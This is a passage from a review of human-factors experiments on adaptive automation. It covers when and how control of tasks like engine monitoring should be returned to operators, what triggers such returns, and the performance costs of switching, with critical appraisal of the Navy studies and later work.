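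### Spells of automation during manual work

In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) added periods of automation to a manual task, the reverse of the experiments described so far. Participants controlled a dynamic task by hand, and the computer helped for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, at levels of automation ranging from low to high. Comparison trials used either no automation or full automation throughout. Participants also monitored a set of gauges as a second task. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports 30 participants.

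In Kaber and Endsley's experiment, the schedule for alternating between manual and automated control made little difference to situation awareness or to performance on the main task. The level of automation mattered far more for both. Low-level automation gave the best performance, while intermediate levels gave better situation awareness without improving performance or reducing workload. Participants monitored the gauges better when the main task was automated for a larger share of the time, which Kaber and Endsley attributed to the attention this freed.

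Kaber and Endsley found worse monitoring with more manual work, which does not contradict the Navy results because a different task changed hands. In the Navy experiments, participants took back the gauges and later monitored those same gauges better. Kaber and Endsley's participants did more or less of another task while they monitored gauges that they had been responsible for all along. Their result shows that returning one task to an operator worsens his monitoring of others while he performs it. An engineer who takes back the engines will probably watch his other panels less well until he hands the engines over again, and a commander has to weigh that against any improvement in how he monitors the engine gauges afterwards.

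The result is also weak evidence against the idea that spells of manual control keep an operator's understanding fresh. If they did, people who controlled the task for 80% of the time should have understood it better than people who controlled it for 40%, but the difference was apparently small. A moderate effect might not have shown up with thirty participants spread over many combinations. The researchers also assessed awareness in trials that mixed the two kinds of work, not in the minutes after a manual spell, when a refreshed understanding should have been most useful.

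Later writers have credited these experiments with more than they showed. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites Kaber and Endsley and the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and his colleagues among seven studies said to show that adaptive automation improves performance and awareness, reduces workload and maintains skills. Some of the other studies may support the claim about skills better, but the 1996 experiment measured fault detection over 90 minutes, which is far too short to show skill decay. Neither experiment was designed to test whether returning a task preserves skills, so a navy could not rely on them as evidence that ten-minute returns would keep its operators proficient.

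### Attention, practice or a break in the routine

The ten minutes of manual work might have restored participants' attention to the gauges, taught them what a fault looks like, or just broken the monotony. The published results make some of these explanations less likely than others.

Teaching is the easiest explanation to doubt, at least if it means only that the manual period taught people to recognise a fault. Participants in the team's earlier experiment could already spot most faults when watching the gauges was their only task, and the pilots worked by hand before their automated blocks began. More importantly, the benefit shrank over the following 40 minutes. People don't forget what a fault looks like in that time, so an improvement that came only from learning to recognise one should have lasted until the end of the session.

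A subtler kind of learning fits better, in which the manual period may have changed how often participants expected to have to respond. Suppose that the gauges go wrong 16 times in ten minutes and the automation corrects 14 of those faults, figures typical of other experiments with the same task. Someone working by hand deals with all 16 in ten minutes, while someone backing up the automation would need 80 minutes to meet as many. A person who has just dealt with 16 faults has good reason to keep looking, but less reason once the automation resumes and handles nearly everything. The benefit would then fade as his expectations adjusted. The connectionist model described earlier leads to a similar prediction, though in the model the change comes from a weakened habit of responding.

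If expectations are what matter, the laboratory results could be badly misleading about military crews. The engineer's engines almost never develop a fault, so he would take them back for ten minutes, find nothing wrong, and hand them over again with slightly more reason to expect no faults. A manual period like this might do no good and could even make him less watchful, though he would at least have to look at the temperature while controlling it himself.

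Participants may also have been responding to the change itself. In the team's experiment on reliability, people with variable automation caught about 80% of the faults that the automation missed, without ever taking over the gauges. That is higher than the 62% caught after a manual period, although the figures come from different experiments. To a participant, a manual period resembles ten minutes in which the automation's reliability drops to zero. The two interventions may work in the same way, and the manual work itself may not be what improves detection.

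If people catch more engine faults only by taking attention from their other tasks, their tracking and fuel management should get worse. According to Morrison, the groups with constant and variable reliability in the same experiment did these manual tasks equally well. Either participants had attention to spare, or the tasks were too easy for a loss of attention to affect performance. To find out whether a period of manual monitoring is equally harmless, researchers would need to report tracking and fuel performance alongside the detection rate after the automation resumed monitoring the gauges.

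Simple relief from monotony is harder to assess, because none of these experiments had a group that rested. The 90 minutes consisted of three half-hour sessions, so if participants paused between sessions, the control group had two rests and still monitored poorly throughout. This is limited evidence against relief from monotony, because a short pause may provide less relief than ten minutes away from the task, and all participants, including those who took the gauges back, would have had the same pauses.

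Participants also received a warning before the automation resumed, while the control group received no equivalent. The warning effectively reminded participants that they were about to supervise a machine again, which might explain some of the improvement in the next ten minutes. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by keeping the 40-10-40 timeline and changing only what people do in the middle period.

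| Comparison group, minutes 40 to 50 | What it would mean if the group did as well as the manual group |
|---|---|
| Rests away from the screen | Relief from monotony is enough |
| Works by hand on a different task that had been automated | A change of activity is enough |
| Keeps the automation, with a signal pointing out every fault it corrects | Seeing faults is enough, without responsibility for them |
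| Keeps the automation, with a reminder that it can miss faults | The warning is enough |
| Takes the gauges back, but no faults occur | Responsibility is enough, without practice |

These comparisons need much larger groups than the Navy experiments had, because a rest might well help too, and the difference between two effective treatments is harder to detect. If a manual period raised detection to 62% and a rest raised it to 50%, and individuals again varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, each group would need about 44 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six groups, including one that takes the gauges back in the usual way, would need more than 260 people. A laboratory with students could run that experiment over a year or two, but a squadron could not. A squadron with enough people for only two groups should compare crews who take back a healthy system with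 crews who never take it back, because in service the system will nearly always be healthy.

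## Experiments on what should trigger the return

The Navy's 40-10-40 experiment gave the gauges back to some operators and not others, always at minute 40. A crew on a long patrol also needs a rule for when to give them back. The rule can depend on a clock, the task, some sign of how the operator is doing, or the operator's own choice.

| Trigger | When the flight engineer would take the engines back | Main weakness |
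|---|---|---|
| Clock | For ten minutes every hour | He may be busy with something urgent |
| Poor performance | After he misses too many faults | There have to be faults to miss |
| Task load | When fuel and radio work is light | The software keeps the engines when he is most likely to neglect them |
| Gaze | When he has not looked at the gauges for five minutes | A glance prevents the return even if he takes nothing in |
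| Brain activity | When electrodes pick up a pattern associated with low vigilance | The pattern may have other causes |
| Self-report | When he rates himself as tired or overloaded | The questions interrupt him, and he may misjudge himself |
| Own choice | When he thinks he should | He has to notice that he has drifted |

A rule also has to specify whether a task should move to the operator or to the automation. In the Navy experiment, people who monitored poorly got more work, on the assumption that they had stopped paying attention. Most other adaptive systems reduce the work of people who perform poorly, on the assumption that they are overloaded. The NRC gives poor performance and high workload as examples of triggers, and notes that writers have proposed adaptive automation as a remedy for complacency and fading manual skills. But a system that takes over a task whenever the operator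 struggles could worsen complacency and skill loss while reducing workload.

### A clock and a driver's gaze

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, used a driving simulator to compare returning control to the driver at fixed intervals with returning it when the driver looked away from the road. Each driver made three trips along 88 km of motorway in a car that steered itself and kept its distance from the traffic ahead. On one trip the automation drove almost the whole way. On another it switched off after every six minutes, and the driver took over for one minute. On the third it switched off for a minute whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds or more. Forty-six experienced drivers took part, and the analysis covers 37 of them.

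Drivers did better in the first minute after a handover when it was triggered by the clock than when it was triggered by their gaze. They looked at the road more steadily, and after about ten seconds their steering was more stable. After gaze-triggered handovers, their attention to the road rose and fell for most of the minute. With either trigger, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car. Merat and colleagues concluded that people regain control better when they expect the handover.

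Expectation may not be the whole explanation. The gaze trigger returned control to drivers who had just spent ten seconds looking elsewhere, so they were less prepared than drivers who got control back on a timer. Any trigger that responds to inattention returns the task when the operator is least prepared for it. This problem is more serious in a car than on the patrol aircraft, where a healthy engine can probably run for half a minute before the engineer has to do anything.

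Drivers also learned to prevent the handovers by facing the road, which kept the automation on. About half were doing this by the third handover, and only one driver looked away often enough to cause all nine possible handovers. So the rule soon stopped giving many drivers any practice at driving. It may still have kept them looking at the road to avoid the minute of manual driving, though a driver can face the road while thinking about something else.

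If a gaze trigger works only by threatening to return control, a chime might work as well. The engineer's system could sound a chime when he has not looked at the engine gauges for five minutes, and leave the software in control. An experiment on gaze-triggered return should therefore include a group that hears the chime but is not given control.

Returning control on a fixed schedule also has a drawback. Taking over for one minute in every seven means driving manually for 14% of the trip, and Merat and colleagues doubted that regular switching was a practical way to keep drivers in the loop. Their formal comparison of the two triggers covered only the first handover of each trip, and it measured how well people took over but not whether either trigger made them better supervisors while the car drove itself.

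### Poor performance

A trigger based on missed faults becomes accurate only after a fair number of faults. Suppose the automation misses eight faults in 40 minutes, and the operator takes the gauges back if he catches fewer than 57% of them, the limit in the Navy experiment. A poor monitor, who catches 35% of such faults on average, would have about a 10% chance of catching at least five and avoiding the return. A good monitor, who catches 75%, would have about an 11% chance of catching four or fewer and getting the gauges back unnecessarily. These error rates are tolerable, but if the engineer's software misses only one fault a year, collecting the same evidence about him would take eight years.

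Designers can get more data by scoring the tasks that operators always do themselves. Montgomery (2001) did this in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, a report for NASA. Students kept the water in two reservoirs between set limits, clicked on a bar when it turned red, and watched four gauges. In the simpler version, the computer took over the gauges when a reservoir went outside its limits. In the fuller version, it also took over if the student missed more than 10% of gauge events or responded to the bar unusually slowly four times in a row.

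In the first experiment, with 17 students, the computer sometimes also gave the gauges back to the students once their performance had recovered. In that condition, students made more mode errors, acting as if they controlled the gauges when the computer did. They pressed a gauge key by mistake on about 9% of the screen updates during automation, compared with 6% when they decided for themselves when to take the gauges back, and about 1% when they controlled the switches in both directions.

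These mistakes were harmless, since the key did nothing. The opposite mistake, thinking that the software is still controlling the engines, is more dangerous for a crew that has just received a task, because the engineer will ignore a rising temperature. Montgomery's measure of mode errors did not include this second kind.

In a second experiment, with 18 students, the computer signalled when to switch in either direction and the student pressed the key. Students who switched this way made no more mode errors than those who only controlled the return. Montgomery suggested that making the switch themselves had kept the students aware of who was responsible for the gauges. This is plausible, but 18 students are too few to rule out a modest difference in mode errors.

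The second experiment also tested a delayed rule, under which the computer reacted only after performance had stayed bad for two updates in a row. Students scored about 14% more points with this rule than when the computer reacted immediately. However, they earned gauge points only for resetting the gauges by hand, and the delayed rule left them in manual control longer. When Montgomery adjusted the scores for this, the difference was no longer significant. Each monitoring period lasted less than ten minutes, which is probably too short for vigilance to fade, so the experiments can't show which trigger would best restore it.

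Some performance measures improve as the operator's condition worsens. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) describes an experiment in which professional train drivers worked simulated eight-hour shifts. When moderately tired, the drivers made more unnecessary actions, such as braking more than they had to. When extremely tired, they stopped making these errors but failed to act when they should have. A trigger based on unnecessary braking would have classified the most exhausted drivers as recovered.

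Performance triggers may also be unpleasant to work under. Sauer and colleagues (2012) compared them with event-based triggers and operator control at different levels of environmental stress, and Sauer and Wastell published related work in 2013. According to Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, people sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety with the performance trigger than with the other two. In the 2012 experiment, performance on the main task did not clearly differ between the three. Johnson suggests that operators worry about losing control when they make a mistake. A crew member who gets extra work after a mistake might also feel punished, particularly if the commander can see why the system returned the task.

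### Task load

With a task-load trigger, the system counts something in the environment, such as radio messages or nearby ships. It gives help when the count is high and takes it away when the count is low, without having to assess the operator.

*Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control in Simulated Submarine Track Management* (Chen, Visser and colleagues, 2017) tested this in one of three experiments on submarine tracking. The automation gathered and analysed information but left decisions to the participant. When it ran continuously, it improved performance and reduced workload compared with manual work, but participants had poorer situation awareness. When participants switched it on and off as they wished, the benefits were moderate and awareness still suffered. When task load determined the switching, neither performance nor workload improved, and awareness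 was again worse than in manual work.

Participants regularly got the work back in quiet periods, yet their awareness was still worse than if they had never had help, which is discouraging for periodic return. But awareness over the whole task is not the same as the chance of catching a later failure. None of the three arrangements significantly harmed performance when participants had to go back to manual work, so a periodic return had little loss to reduce. The automation also only gave participants information, and pooled experiments suggest that losses are greater when automation acts for people. A submarine crew whose software classified vessels without asking might gain more from the same schedule.

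### Brain activity

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Slower rhythms, in the theta and alpha bands, tend to strengthen as people become less vigilant, and faster beta rhythms tend to strengthen as they become more alert. A common index of engagement is therefore

engagement = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

A system can return a task when the index falls below a fixed threshold, or when it has been falling for some time. In a 1998 experiment that Montgomery summarises, Frederick Freeman and colleagues found that people tracked a target better when the system responded to the direction of change in the index than when it used a fixed threshold. This may be because people's normal levels differ, so a single threshold does not suit everyone.

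*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) reports the most realistic test. Fourteen professional Italian controllers each supervised two 45-minute scenarios based on traffic at Munich airport. In one scenario, highly automated software handled almost everything throughout. In the other, the system checked the controller's EEG every five minutes. If the EEG had mostly indicated low vigilance, the controller got part of the work back. If it had mostly indicated high vigilance, the software took over again.

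The system's vigilance score was a weighted sum of the strengths of several brain rhythms, averaged over 30 seconds. To set the weights for each controller, the researchers first recorded 15 minutes of monitoring. They treated the first five minutes, during which they asked two questions about the traffic, as vigilant and the last five as not vigilant. Nobody checked whether the controller was missing more by then, so the score measures how closely a controller's brain activity resembles their activity late in a dull session.

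With constant automation, the average EEG score fell by 49.9% over the scenario. With the EEG trigger, it fell by 21.4%, and controllers spent 39% of the time in the low-vigilance state instead of 60%. But the researchers used the same score to trigger the return of control and to judge whether it had worked. Giving clearances by hand may change a controller's EEG simply because he is busier, even if he would be no quicker to notice a failure.

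Eye tracking, a separate measure, showed that controllers looked at new aircraft sooner in the adaptive scenario. However, they may have looked sooner because they had to accept each new aircraft by hand when automation was low, whereas the software did this for them when automation was high. The experiment did not directly measure how well controllers performed, and their ratings of workload and mind wandering did not differ significantly between the scenarios.

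Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test random switching, which they expected to help too, though less than well-timed switching. The benefit could therefore come entirely from having some manual work. Returning the same amount of work on a timer might help as much, and the controller would not need to wear fifteen electrodes or complete a calibration session. Four of the ten researchers, including the first author, worked for BrainSigns, a company in Rome, which is another reason for an independent replication.

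### Ratings of workload, fatigue and trust

Asking operators how they feel is much easier than measuring their brain activity. Griffiths and colleagues tested whether the answers predict how well operators handle a failure a few minutes later. In their air traffic experiment with 204 students, the simulation paused every three minutes, and students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. The automation was 80% reliable, and its six failures came about three minutes after a pause. The researchers compared each student's last two ratings before a failure with that student's average.

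Students who used the highlighting aid took 12.1 seconds less to resolve each conflict than those whose automation moved the aircraft itself, and both groups resolved about the same number of conflicts. But students with the aid also intervened more often between aircraft that were not going to come too close.

Across both groups, the odds that a student resolved a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75 after each one-point rise in workload and 1.40 after each one-point rise in fatigue, and rose by a factor of 1.36 after each one-point rise in trust. A student who normally resolved 70% of missed conflicts would resolve about 57% after a one-point rise in workload, about 63% after the same rise in fatigue, and about 76% after the same rise in trust.

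These effects would be large enough to use in a trigger if they were dependable. But Griffiths and colleagues got different results in an earlier study (2022) with 102 students and the automation that acted.

| Rating that rose above the student's own average | 2022, automation that acted | 2025, automation that acted | 2025, automation that highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | No detectable effect | Fewer conflicts resolved | Fewer resolved, and more slowly |
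| Fatigue | Faster, if the student was not usually tired | No detectable effect | Fewer resolved |
| Trust | Slower, especially if the student's trust was usually high | No detectable effect | More resolved |

The first two columns of results cover the same task and automation but disagree in every row. A designer following the 2022 study would have returned control when trust rose, but one following the 2025 study might return it when trust fell. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust can reflect a better sense of when the automation will fail, which would help, but it could also reflect a run of good luck. A rating from 1 to 10 can't distinguish the two. The apparent differences between the last two columns may be due to chance, because the researchers found no good evidence that the effects depended on the kind of automation.

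Even the workload result, the strongest in the newer study, doesn't support returning control. If students miss more failures when they feel overloaded, giving them another task could make them miss even more. It might be better to wait until their workload drops before returning control. The questions also interrupted the simulation 30 times in 90 minutes, which a crew could not accept.

### The operator's own choice

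Hinss and colleagues prefer adaptive systems to adaptable ones for managing mental state, because adaptable systems assume that people can judge their own condition accurately. That assumption is a particular problem for periodic return, because an engineer whose mind has wandered has to notice this before he can decide to take back control of the engines, and by then he may have recovered much of his attention.

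People's choices also depend on what they gain from them. In Montgomery's first experiment, students who controlled every switch between manual and automated mode kept the gauges in manual most of the time, presumably because they earned points for resetting them by hand. But when the computer took over the gauges and left the student to take them back, they stayed automated for much longer than when the computer returned them. An engineer gains nothing by running a healthy engine manually, so he may seldom ask for control.

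But people seem to manage a change better if they have agreed to it. The newest military evidence comes from *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 US Army aviators worked with a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. A computer model estimated their workload and determined when automation should step in. The handoff was forced in some sessions and voluntary in others. The researchers also varied whether the display showed what the automation was doing and why.

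Aviators kept a much better understanding of the situation across voluntary handoffs than across forced ones. They also relied on the automation more appropriately, by the measures Vogl and colleagues used, and spent less time watching a task while it was automated. The researchers consider the extra watching excessive, so they count the reduction as an improvement. Watching less may help with workload, but an aviator who rarely looks at an automated task would have difficulty catching a silent failure. The researchers recommend voluntary handoffs for Army aviation. That advice would be safer for crews who depend on their own monitoring if an experiment showed that aviators still caught failures when handoffs were voluntary.

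Aviators who used the explanatory display had a higher workload and understood the situation less well, although earlier reviews had found that transparent displays usually help. The extra information may have been too much for people who were already doing several tasks at once. A system that returns control of the engines to the engineer should probably notify him in a few words and let him ask for the reason later.

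Montgomery's signalled switches and the Army's voluntary handoffs are both compromises in which the computer proposes a change and the operator makes it. But these proposals were mainly to take work away, and an engineer may well be less willing to accept one that adds work.

### Johnson's ranking of triggers

Johnson combined 35 studies published from 2000 onwards that compared adaptive or adaptable automation with fixed automation or manual work. The results are approximate standardised differences (Hedges' *g*), with positive values favouring adaptive automation.

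| Outcome | Approximate *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider, not stated |

A *g* of 0.30 means that the average operator with adaptive automation would do better than about 62% of those without it. That would be a useful gain for a crew if it were reliable. Johnson also reports that triggers based on the operator's state worked best, followed by those based on events, and that those based on performance worked worst and least consistently.

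There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. All three stated intervals are exactly half a unit wide, which would be surprising for outcomes that different sets of studies measured in different ways. The paper does not list the 35 studies, so nobody can recalculate the results. It also gives no figures for the ranking of triggers and omits the promised statistics on how much the studies disagreed. The reference list attaches the title of Endsley and Kaber's 1999 paper to their 2004 experiment, and two of its web links contain a ChatGPT tag. The analysis may still be right, but someone should check it against the original studies before a designer uses it to choose a trigger.

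Even if the averages are right, they don't isolate the effect of returning work to operators, because they also include systems that give operators help. A large drop in workload presumably comes mostly from the help. The averages also leave out the Navy experiments of the 1990s, which tested periodic return most directly. Only two of the 35 studies tested people on manual work afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found slightly worse manual performance after adaptive automation. None of the 35 measured skill over the long term.

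An experimenter could test whether a state-based trigger justifies the use of sensors by pairing operators. One operator in each pair would regain control of the engines whenever his EEG or gaze indicated low vigilance. The other would regain control equally often and for equally long, but at regular intervals. Both would then face a silent failure at the same point in the session. If the two groups caught the failure equally often, the timing of the returns would not matter much and the sensors would be unnecessary.

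Until someone runs that comparison, a squadron that wants to try periodic return has more reason to use a clock. This method needs no equipment or record of past failures, and the engineer knows when to expect the change. The squadron could let him postpone a return by, say, fifteen minutes if he was busy with something urgent. If he postponed most returns, the squadron would learn that its patrols left too little time for the extra work.

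## Experiments on the costs of switching control

Returning control of the engines to a squadron's engineer every hour can also cause problems. He may be clumsy for a while after he takes over, his other work may suffer while he controls the engines, and he may lose track of whether he or the software is in charge. US Navy researchers looked for the first two problems in the early 1990s and found less harm than they had predicted, although most of their experiments could have missed a brief drop in performance.

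### Measuring an automation deficit

The automation deficit is the drop in performance just after a handover. In *Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits*, Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez (1992) say it can appear as slower or less accurate responses, stress, or a feeling of not being in control. They measured it by comparing the first few seconds of manual work with performance about a minute later.

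Suppose the engineer takes back control of the oil cooler from the automation. The temperature is off target by an average of 5 degrees in the first 20 seconds and by only 2 degrees a minute later, so his deficit by this measure is 3 degrees. But he might have had the same trouble after any interruption, such as a long radio call. To show that automation caused the deficit, an experimenter needs a second group that stops controlling the temperature to do something else, and preferably a third that never stops.

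Experiments also have to measure performance over the right period. A few seconds of poor performance barely change a ten-minute average, and a comparison that stops after one minute misses any loss that appears later.

### Ten minutes by hand, ten automated, ten by hand

The Navy's main test is in the third report of a series by Raja Parasuraman's group. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1991), Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues had 24 non-pilots track a target, watch engine gauges and manage fuel in four half-hour sessions over two days. Participants did all three tasks by hand for the first and last ten minutes of each session. In the middle ten minutes, software took over tracking for one group of six, the gauges for a second and the fuel for a third. The remaining six never had automation and spent those ten minutes on an unrelated reaction-time task.

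Participants still had to supervise the automated task. The software occasionally made small lapses, such as correcting a gauge after ten seconds instead of four. After some sessions, the experimenters asked participants how many lapses they had noticed. Participants reported about half of the lapses in tracking, 40% of those on the gauges and 25% of those in fuel management.

The researchers expected people to do worse when they took the task back, but they found no significant difference on any measure.

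| Measure | Manual work before automation | Manual work after automation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error (pixels) | 135.4 | 127.9 | 5.6% better |
| Time to respond to a gauge fault | 3.79 s | 3.47 s | 8.4% better |
| Gauge faults caught | 86.2% | 83.1% | 3.6% worse |
| Error in fuel level (gallons) | 464 | 443 | 4.6% better |

These figures make a large and lasting deficit unlikely, but they are weak evidence about the first few seconds. If tracking error had doubled for 15 seconds after the handover and then returned to normal, the ten-minute average would have risen by only 2.5%. Practice could easily have hidden a rise of that size, because people were still improving between the first manual period and the second. The gauge results are even less informative about the first minute, because faults came at least 90 seconds apart and so at most one could have occurred in that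 time.

The automation also held the aircraft symbol almost still at the centre of the window while it was in control, so participants resumed tracking with almost no error. The engineer would have the same advantage if he took over a healthy engine running at a steady temperature, but not in an emergency.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, the second report in the series, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) summarise what appears to be the same experiment. They report no evidence of a "sustained" cost, which is a more accurate description of what ten-minute averages can show. They also report that the changes did not differ significantly from those in the group without automation, but with six people in each group, that comparison would have detected only a large difference.

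### What the other tasks lose

Returning a task to an operator adds work even when the handover is perfect. In the first report of the series, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy (1992) tested eight people on the three tasks separately and in combination. Performance on each task got worse as people took on the others, most clearly for tracking and the gauges.

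In the ten-minute experiment, people did about 12.5% better on the other tasks, averaged over four measures, while the software ran one task. Returning that task to them would presumably remove roughly this advantage. However, the advantage was statistically reliable only in the first of the four sessions. After that, people became better at doing all three tasks by hand, while their performance with automation improved little.

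This is somewhat reassuring for an experienced crew, since practice seems to make the extra work less taxing. But participants did the same three tasks at the same difficulty throughout their two hours in the laboratory. An engineer with twenty years' experience may easily take back control of the engines on a quiet patrol but have no spare capacity when the radio is busy.

### Longer automation and unannounced failures

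Meghan Carmody and Jonathan Gluckman did find a deficit after a longer automated period, in an experiment included in Morrison's 1993 collection. Sixteen men from the Naval Air Warfare Center worked with either the gauges or the fuel automated for 20 minutes. The automation then failed without warning, and they did everything by hand for the last ten minutes. Carmody and Gluckman compared these sessions with others in which the same men worked by hand throughout.

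Participants managed fuel worse after the fuel automation failed, but they did not do significantly worse on the gauges after the gauge automation failed. Carmody and Gluckman had predicted this, because the right response to a fuel problem depends on the levels in the tanks and on which pumps have failed, so someone who has not been following the system has to work out its current state first.

The fuel deficit was significant only from the sixth to the tenth minute after the failure, although a deficit caused by automation should be worst at the start. Early mistakes may have taken time to show, because a badly chosen pump changes the level in a tank gradually. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers compared several periods and tasks. An experimenter who looked only at the first minute would have found no significant deficit.

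Carmody and Gluckman also tested another sixteen people by freezing the simulation and asking them about it. People understood the fuel system less well after automated fuel management than after automated gauge monitoring, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = .06). The failures in the first experiment were probably less surprising than they sound, because each man had four sessions with automation and it failed after 20 minutes every time.

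In a more severe test, Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment on constant and variable reliability switched off the gauge automation completely for the last 20 minutes, after 100 minutes of use. People whose automation had constant reliability then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than people whose automation had variable reliability. During practice, both groups had done the task by hand about equally well.

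Some participants may have done badly after the shutdown because they did not realise that they now had the whole task, rather than because they had lost ability. Normally, a red light came on when the automation detected a fault, and a green light stayed on when it missed one. After the shutdown, the green light presumably stayed on through every fault, and the clearest clue to the change was that the red light no longer appeared. The engineer could do just as badly if his software stopped checking the gauges without an alert, even if he could run the engines well by hand.

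### Switching every few seconds

Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, note that pilots in the Gulf War often spent less than 30 seconds over a target, during which they handed off other tasks to concentrate on delivering the weapon. The researchers therefore tested cycles much shorter than ten minutes on six pilots, who averaged about 3,700 flying hours. Two were primarily military aviators.

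The pilots monitored gauges and managed fuel by hand throughout. In five-minute trials at three levels of difficulty, tracking switched between the pilot and the computer every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The display changed to show which had control.

Pilots tracked better with 15-second cycles than with 60-second cycles, but cycle length had no significant effect on the other two tasks. In the first 15 seconds after each automated period, cycle length did not affect tracking. The extra error in the longer cycles therefore probably came later in the manual period. An automation deficit would instead produce the largest errors at the beginning.

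The experiment had only six pilots, too few to rule out a modest deficit, and no trials of continuous manual tracking for comparison. Scallen and colleagues nevertheless concluded that very short cycles disrupt performance when people have several tasks, and they described trade-offs between the tasks. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the tracking results, in which errors were smallest with the shortest cycles.

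One of the experiments in Morrison, by Brian Hilburn and others, also gave some evidence against frequent switching. Participants could call on automation to do their tracking for two minutes at a time, and did so between three and ten times in 20 minutes. In other sessions the computer switched the automation on and off, copying the pattern another participant had chosen. Preliminary results showed that performance was slightly worse with automation overall, but the difference was smaller when participants chose when to switch it on. Performance on all three measures was worse in sessions with more switches.

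People who are struggling may ask for help more often, so the switches did not necessarily cause the poor performance. Analyzing only the sessions that copied someone else's pattern would avoid this problem, because those participants did not choose the number of switches.

Frequent switching can be hard to avoid when workload triggers the automation. Scallen and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which the system takes over a task when the pilot is overloaded and gives it back when his workload drops, which raises his workload enough to trigger the automation again. They warn that the pilot may switch the system off. A delay before each change, like the one Montgomery tested, would slow this cycle, and a fixed schedule avoids it.

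### Making a task easier to take back

Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez, at the Naval Research Laboratory, tested whether a better display could reduce the deficit. Twenty of the laboratory's staff, two of them licensed pilots, followed an enemy aircraft with a gunsight while assessing other targets. The computer took over the assessment whenever the gunsight task became difficult and returned it to them when the task became easier.

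For some targets, participants only had to check the computer's colour-coded label. For others, they had to judge from the target's behaviour whether it was hostile. For example, a fighter on a constant bearing was hostile, and one turning away was neutral. Someone who had not been following the targets would need time to see which way a fighter was heading.

The researchers compared four displays, with five people using each. One looked like a radar screen with moving symbols, and participants touched a target to classify it. Another listed the targets in a table, and participants entered commands on a keypad. The third combined the radar picture with the keypad, and the fourth combined the table with the touchscreen.

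Ballas and colleagues predicted that the radar-and-touch design would make the task easier to resume, and they report that the results supported this. But touching the targets directly had some adverse effects on the gunsight task that participants were doing at the same time. Similarly, a display that makes it easy for the engineer to take over the engines could also draw his attention away from the fuel.

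The experiment had only five people per display, so it gives weak support for any particular design. Its handovers also came just as the other task became easier, which a crew can't expect when it gets a task back because the automation has failed.

### Returning part of a task

A squadron could reduce the performance loss when control returns by giving the engineer only part of the job, and the Navy's evidence suggests that how it divides the job matters. Morrison also reports an experiment in which Gluckman and others tested ten active-duty personnel and Naval Academy cadets with little or no flying experience. The software took over all or part of a task for ten minutes.

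When the gauges were partly automated, the software corrected readings that were too high and participants corrected those that were too low. Participants therefore had to notice a fault and then decide whether it was theirs to correct. They rated this arrangement as more demanding than any other automated one. They also rated it as more demanding than fully manual work, but not significantly so.

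The software ran the fuel management task except for the emergency pumps, which participants had to use when certain other pumps failed. Sharing the task this way did not raise the workload, but participants tracked significantly better than in manual work only when the software ran the whole fuel task. In the ten minutes after automation ended, they managed fuel and gauges about as well as before it began. This comparison also found no automation deficit, though it too used ten-minute averages.

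Scallen and Hancock (2001), in *Implementing adaptive function allocation*, tested transfers of part of a task in a flight simulation that combined tracking, monitoring and target identification. Tracking usually got worse when a surface target first appeared, and automation at that point prevented the decline. But when the system automated only part of the tracking, performance became more variable. An average can hide this variability, since a pilot who alternates between very good and very poor tracking may score the same as a steady one.

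Both experiments studied dividing a task to relieve the operator, not returning part of it to keep him alert. Still, they suggest that the job a squadron returns to its engineer should have clear boundaries. He could take over all the checks on one engine while the software kept checking the others. If he and the software instead split the checks on each engine by the direction of the fault, he would have to work out at every alarm whether he was supposed to act.

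*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* describes cycling control between operator and automation as a problematic long-term strategy because of "hand-over" costs. A permanent division of tasks would avoid handovers, but operators would practice only the tasks they keep and could still lose the skills they need for the rest.

### The Navy's 1993 guidelines

Jeffrey Morrison, David Cohen and Jonathan Gluckman drew up 13 provisional guidelines for adaptive automation in tactical cockpits. Most of the guidelines cite experiments, but several go beyond what the results support.

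| Guideline | Advice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Automate the harder, less rewarding tasks, and even out the difficulty of the rest | An inference from experiments that varied task difficulty |
| 3 | Expect the largest benefits for continuous control, such as tracking | The 24-person experiment, though responses to gauge faults improved at least as much |
| 4 | Short cycles don't harm manual skill | The same experiment, which lasted two hours per person |
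| 5 | People supervise tasks poorly if they involve diagnosis or past events | The lapses that people noticed in automated tasks |
| 6–8 | The benefits of automating a task fade, and periods of manual control restore monitoring | The 40-10-40 experiments, with weak support for tasks other than gauges |
| 9–10 | Sharing a simple task raises workload and harms awareness, and what people gain from automation they may lose in awareness | Two small studies with mixed results |
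| 11 | Varying how often the operator has to respond may improve supervision | The experiment on constant and variable reliability |
| 12 | Match training feedback to the kind of automation | Training experiments, with no results quoted |
| 13 | Direct, graphical displays make it easier to resume a task | The Naval Research Laboratory experiment |

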